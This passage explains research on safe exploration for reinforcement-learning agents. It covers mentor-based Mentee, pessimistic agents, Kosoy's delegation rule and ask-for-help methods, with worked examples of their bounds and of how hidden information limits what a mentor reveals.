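Another possibility is to provide a heaven, in which the designer gives the agent nearly maximal reward forever. If the agent could recognise this, it would have no reason to explore further. Cohen and colleagues note that this would basically freeze the agent's policy, so the agent would also stop improving.

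The designer could instead remove the danger while the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not their neck. This works only if someone else already knows the dangers and the agent learns enough to judge them before it leaves the protected setting.

Finally, the designer could accept an agent that isn't asymptotically optimal. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may permanently stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which each step's reward counts 10 per cent less than the previous step's. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until an unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent believes there is a 50 per cent chance that this change will never happen.

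At the start, there is a 25 per cent chance that the second action already yields a reward, so trying it once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and receives no reward, the probability that it will ever yield one falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

An agent that stops exploring avoids the lever, but it can settle on a wrong model. If the second action starts to yield reward at step 200, the agent earns half the reward it could from then on. None of these options lets the agent safely explore an unfamiliar danger by itself, so several researchers have the agent ask someone else to act.

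### Letting a mentor explore

A *mentor* is a person or trusted program that can choose an action for the agent when asked. A mentor who knows the dangers can help a careful agent distinguish two worlds that would otherwise look identical. If the mentor takes a risky action only in the world where it is safe, the agent can learn which world it is in from both the choice and the result, without taking the risk on its own judgement.

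Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to its mentor. It assigns a probability to each possible environment and each possible mentor policy. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

It has been proved that the probability of Mentee handing over control goes to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep gaining a fixed amount of information forever. Once it learns almost nothing from watching the mentor, it can accurately predict what following the mentor would earn, and it switches to doing so if its own plan does worse.

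In a simulation, the agents moved around a grid of 100 squares, about a fifth of which contained traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor because it learned where the rewards were. It handed control to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of steps.

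Mentee's guarantee, however, compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so it can still hold after the agent enters a trap, where the mentor would do no better. Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could still lead it to destroy itself while pursuing reward.

### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this gap by making the agent cautious about its own actions too. At each step, their agent does the following:

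1. List the possible world-models from most to least probable, and keep the top ones until they hold more than a share β of the total probability.
2. Find the policy whose worst result in any of those models is as good as possible. That result is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculate what that mentor would earn in that world.
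4. Hand over control if the mentor would earn more than the pessimistic value by a randomly chosen margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, and β is 0.95. The agent considers the first two. A plan worth 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second has a pessimistic value of 0.1, so the agent prefers a plan worth 0.5 in both.

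The safety proof reverses the lever argument, which imagined a world where the next attempt leads to heaven. Cohen and Hutter instead imagine a world that matches the true one until some unprecedented event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No data can rule this world out before the event occurs. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this world, so it assigns a pessimistic value of zero to any action that would cause the event. It then does something else or asks the mentor.

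For a given event, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the initial probability of the imaginary one divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this risk below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999.

The designer doesn't have to describe or even foresee the event, as long as a program could detect it within set limits on time and memory. The mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger either. A mentor who acts needs less knowledge than one who only watches and intervenes because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, a person might never stumble into a complicated fatal sequence of actions, yet fail to notice when an agent is about to carry one out.

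The agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of a request goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor flips a fair coin to choose, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time. But the proof gives no convergence rates, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. The agent also can't tell useful novelties from harmful ones, so a β high enough to prevent an unprecedented disaster may also prevent unprecedented successes.

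### Delegating unless an action is known to be safe

Kosoy obtains definite rates by assuming finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state must take a best action with probability greater than some ε. The advisor may therefore choose badly often, provided the bad choices are harmless in the long run.

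The agent uses Thompson sampling and keeps each hypothesis it draws for many steps. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor would sometimes take that action in the current state. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates the step and observes what the advisor does and what happens next.

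If the agent cares about roughly the next T steps, its regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows like T^(1/4). For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the regret bound is about 32,000 and the number of delegations is about 32. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy followed from the start, so this agent can't make up for entering a trap by doing well inside it.

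The regret bound has large constants, though. It grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so it is 1,000 times larger with 100 hypotheses than with one. With 100 hypotheses and the other constants set to one, the bound exceeds the total reward available in the run unless T is more than about a trillion.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it needs to transfer what it learns between similar states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that what is safe in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor would choose action m(x) in state x, and μ(x, u) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action u, then

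|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·(distance between x and x′).

For example, if L = 2, copying what the mentor did in a state 0.01 away raises the risk on that step by at most 0.02.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help goes to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one. Their proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own correct action.

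Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 90 per cent of the sections never contain a request, so the agent can only guess there. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025 per cent, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The problem is easier if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for this case. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, using occasional requests for help at random times. The agent follows the prediction if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar state, and asks for help otherwise. The learning algorithm keeps wrong predictions rare,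 and the similarity check limits the damage from each one.

The price depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds for a million steps are:

| Numbers describing a state | Requests | Extra risk compared with the mentor, summed over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The share of steps on which the agent makes a request and the total extra risk still go to zero as the run gets longer, but very slowly when states are complicated. The 2025 paper also proves that such an agent earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor would have from the same starting point, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

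Unlike the other agents, this one never needs to observe the effects of actions. It learns what the mentor would do but not why, so it is guaranteed only to come close to matching the mentor. The mentor must be able to handle whatever unfamiliar state the agent is in when it asks for help. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

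### What a mentor does not reveal

A mentor reveals only the parameters that their own actions depend on. A learner whose driving instructor always brakes gently won't find out how hard the car can brake, however many lessons they take. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under a similar condition on how hard the mentor's choices are to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take. The agent then doesn't learn what such an action would have revealed.

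Kosoy excludes this case by requiring the advisor to take a best action at least occasionally in every state. The rarer those actions are, the more often the agent has to delegate. With four possible actions, the bound on delegations is about 25 times as large if the advisor takes the best one once in 1,000 times instead of once in ten.

A mentor may also have reasons the agent can't see, like the experts in the earlier section on imitation. Suppose opening a valve at high pressure would wreck the plant, so an operator opens it only when a gauge hidden from the agent shows low pressure. In the agent's record, the operator opened the valve in half of the situations that looked the same to the agent, and no harm ever followed. Under Kosoy's rule, the agent would count opening the valve as safe. If the pressure is high half the time, the agent's first attempt would have an even chance of wrecking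 the plant.

The proofs don't cover this case, because they all assume that the mentor's choices depend only on what the agent also observes. Asking for help in unfamiliar situations doesn't solve the problem either, since these situations look familiar. Giving the agent the gauge reading would solve it, but the designer first has to discover that the operator was relying on the gauge.
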